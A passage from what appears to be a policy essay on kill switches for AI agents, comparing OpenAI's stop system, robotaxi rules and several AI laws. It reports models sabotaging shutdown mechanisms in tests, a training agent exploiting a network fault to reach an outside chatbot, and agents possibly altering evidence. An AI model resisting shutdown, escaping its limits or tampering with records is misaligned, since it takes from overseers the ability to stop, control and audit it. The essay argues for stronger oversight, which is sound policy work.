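The stop works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. California requires the same independence when remote assistants immobilize a robotaxi, but it matters more for agents. Perez cites artificial laboratory tests in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. He notes a rate of about 16% in more realistic scenarios. Even 16% is too high for a company to rely on an agent to stop itself.

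Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs that use its most advanced models. Services for customers run on separate infrastructure with their own emergency measures, so the 35-second figure doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI could stop a customer's agent. The system blocks new output but not actions already under way, so a similar stop wouldn't recall a bank transfer that an agent had already ordered.

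Thirty-five seconds is a short time for a person, but a large fleet of AI agents can take many actions in that time. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If each agent took one action per second, the fleet could take 350,000 more actions in the 35 seconds after a stop order.

Deciding to stop agents can take much longer than stopping them. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. If OpenAI spent most of that time deciding what to do, a 35-second stop would have saved little time. California's two-minute geofencing rule also doesn't cover the time before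 an official sends a message.

If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output. This makes sense for research, where a lost hour usually does little harm. In a fleet that handles payments, the same design could leave thousands of tasks half done at once, so the company would need a separate way to finish the urgent ones.

It would also need to avoid Waymo's problem of overloaded staff. If a faulty update led 2,000 businesses to call and each call took five minutes, 50 employees would need more than three hours to answer them all. Software that recognized the calls as reports of one fault could alert a manager, who could stop the whole activity much sooner.

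### Existing laws and proposals

Perez found binding stop requirements in only seven of the 40 laws, standards and company policies he examined. Only three provide a way to stop a system that is already running. The table compares these three with a bill in Congress.

| Provision | Who can stop the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The organization using it | No public authority can use the built-in stop |
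| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require a shutdown to prevent imminent physical harm | No single agency is responsible |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer or provider; state agencies can also require a suspension | Applies only after a serious incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill | The developer; the Secretary of Homeland Security could also order a stop | Doesn't cover the servers that run an agent's program |

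Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and the agent in the tax example probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Under Article 26, an organization that has reason to think its high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. But the organization makes that judgment itself, and an affected outsider can't require it to act.

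This is like requiring a stop button in every robotaxi but giving firefighters no right to have anyone press it. Legislators wrote the Act before AI agents were widely used, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's reliance on industry self-regulation can make it a poor fit for agents.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, is closer to California's range of robotaxi powers. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model's output, end access, suspend one pattern of use, or shut a system down. Suspending one pattern of use resembles the DMV's freeway order and would often be enough. Stopping a whole fleet can cause harm if hospitals or utilities depend on it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider that risk.

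Regulators also need to know how well stops work. The EU AI Act usually gives companies up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two for the most widespread incidents. Those deadlines are reasonable for an investigation but far too long for stopping an agent. California and New York also require reports of critical safety incidents, but those laws don't give anyone the power to interrupt a model.

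A report on stopping an AI agent could be modeled on California's immobilization reports. It should give the time of the first complaint, the time the agent stopped, any actions that took effect in between, the tasks left unfinished and how long the company took to resolve them. A regulator could then tell whether the company was slow to answer, slow to decide or unable to carry out the stop.

The company would hold nearly all the evidence, as Cruise did in 2023, and an agent may be able to alter some of it. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve a stopped model and its operating data. Regulators should also let outside investigators examine those records. The CPUC had no such outside check in the Cruise case, but after the Hugging Face attack, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation alongside OpenAI's.
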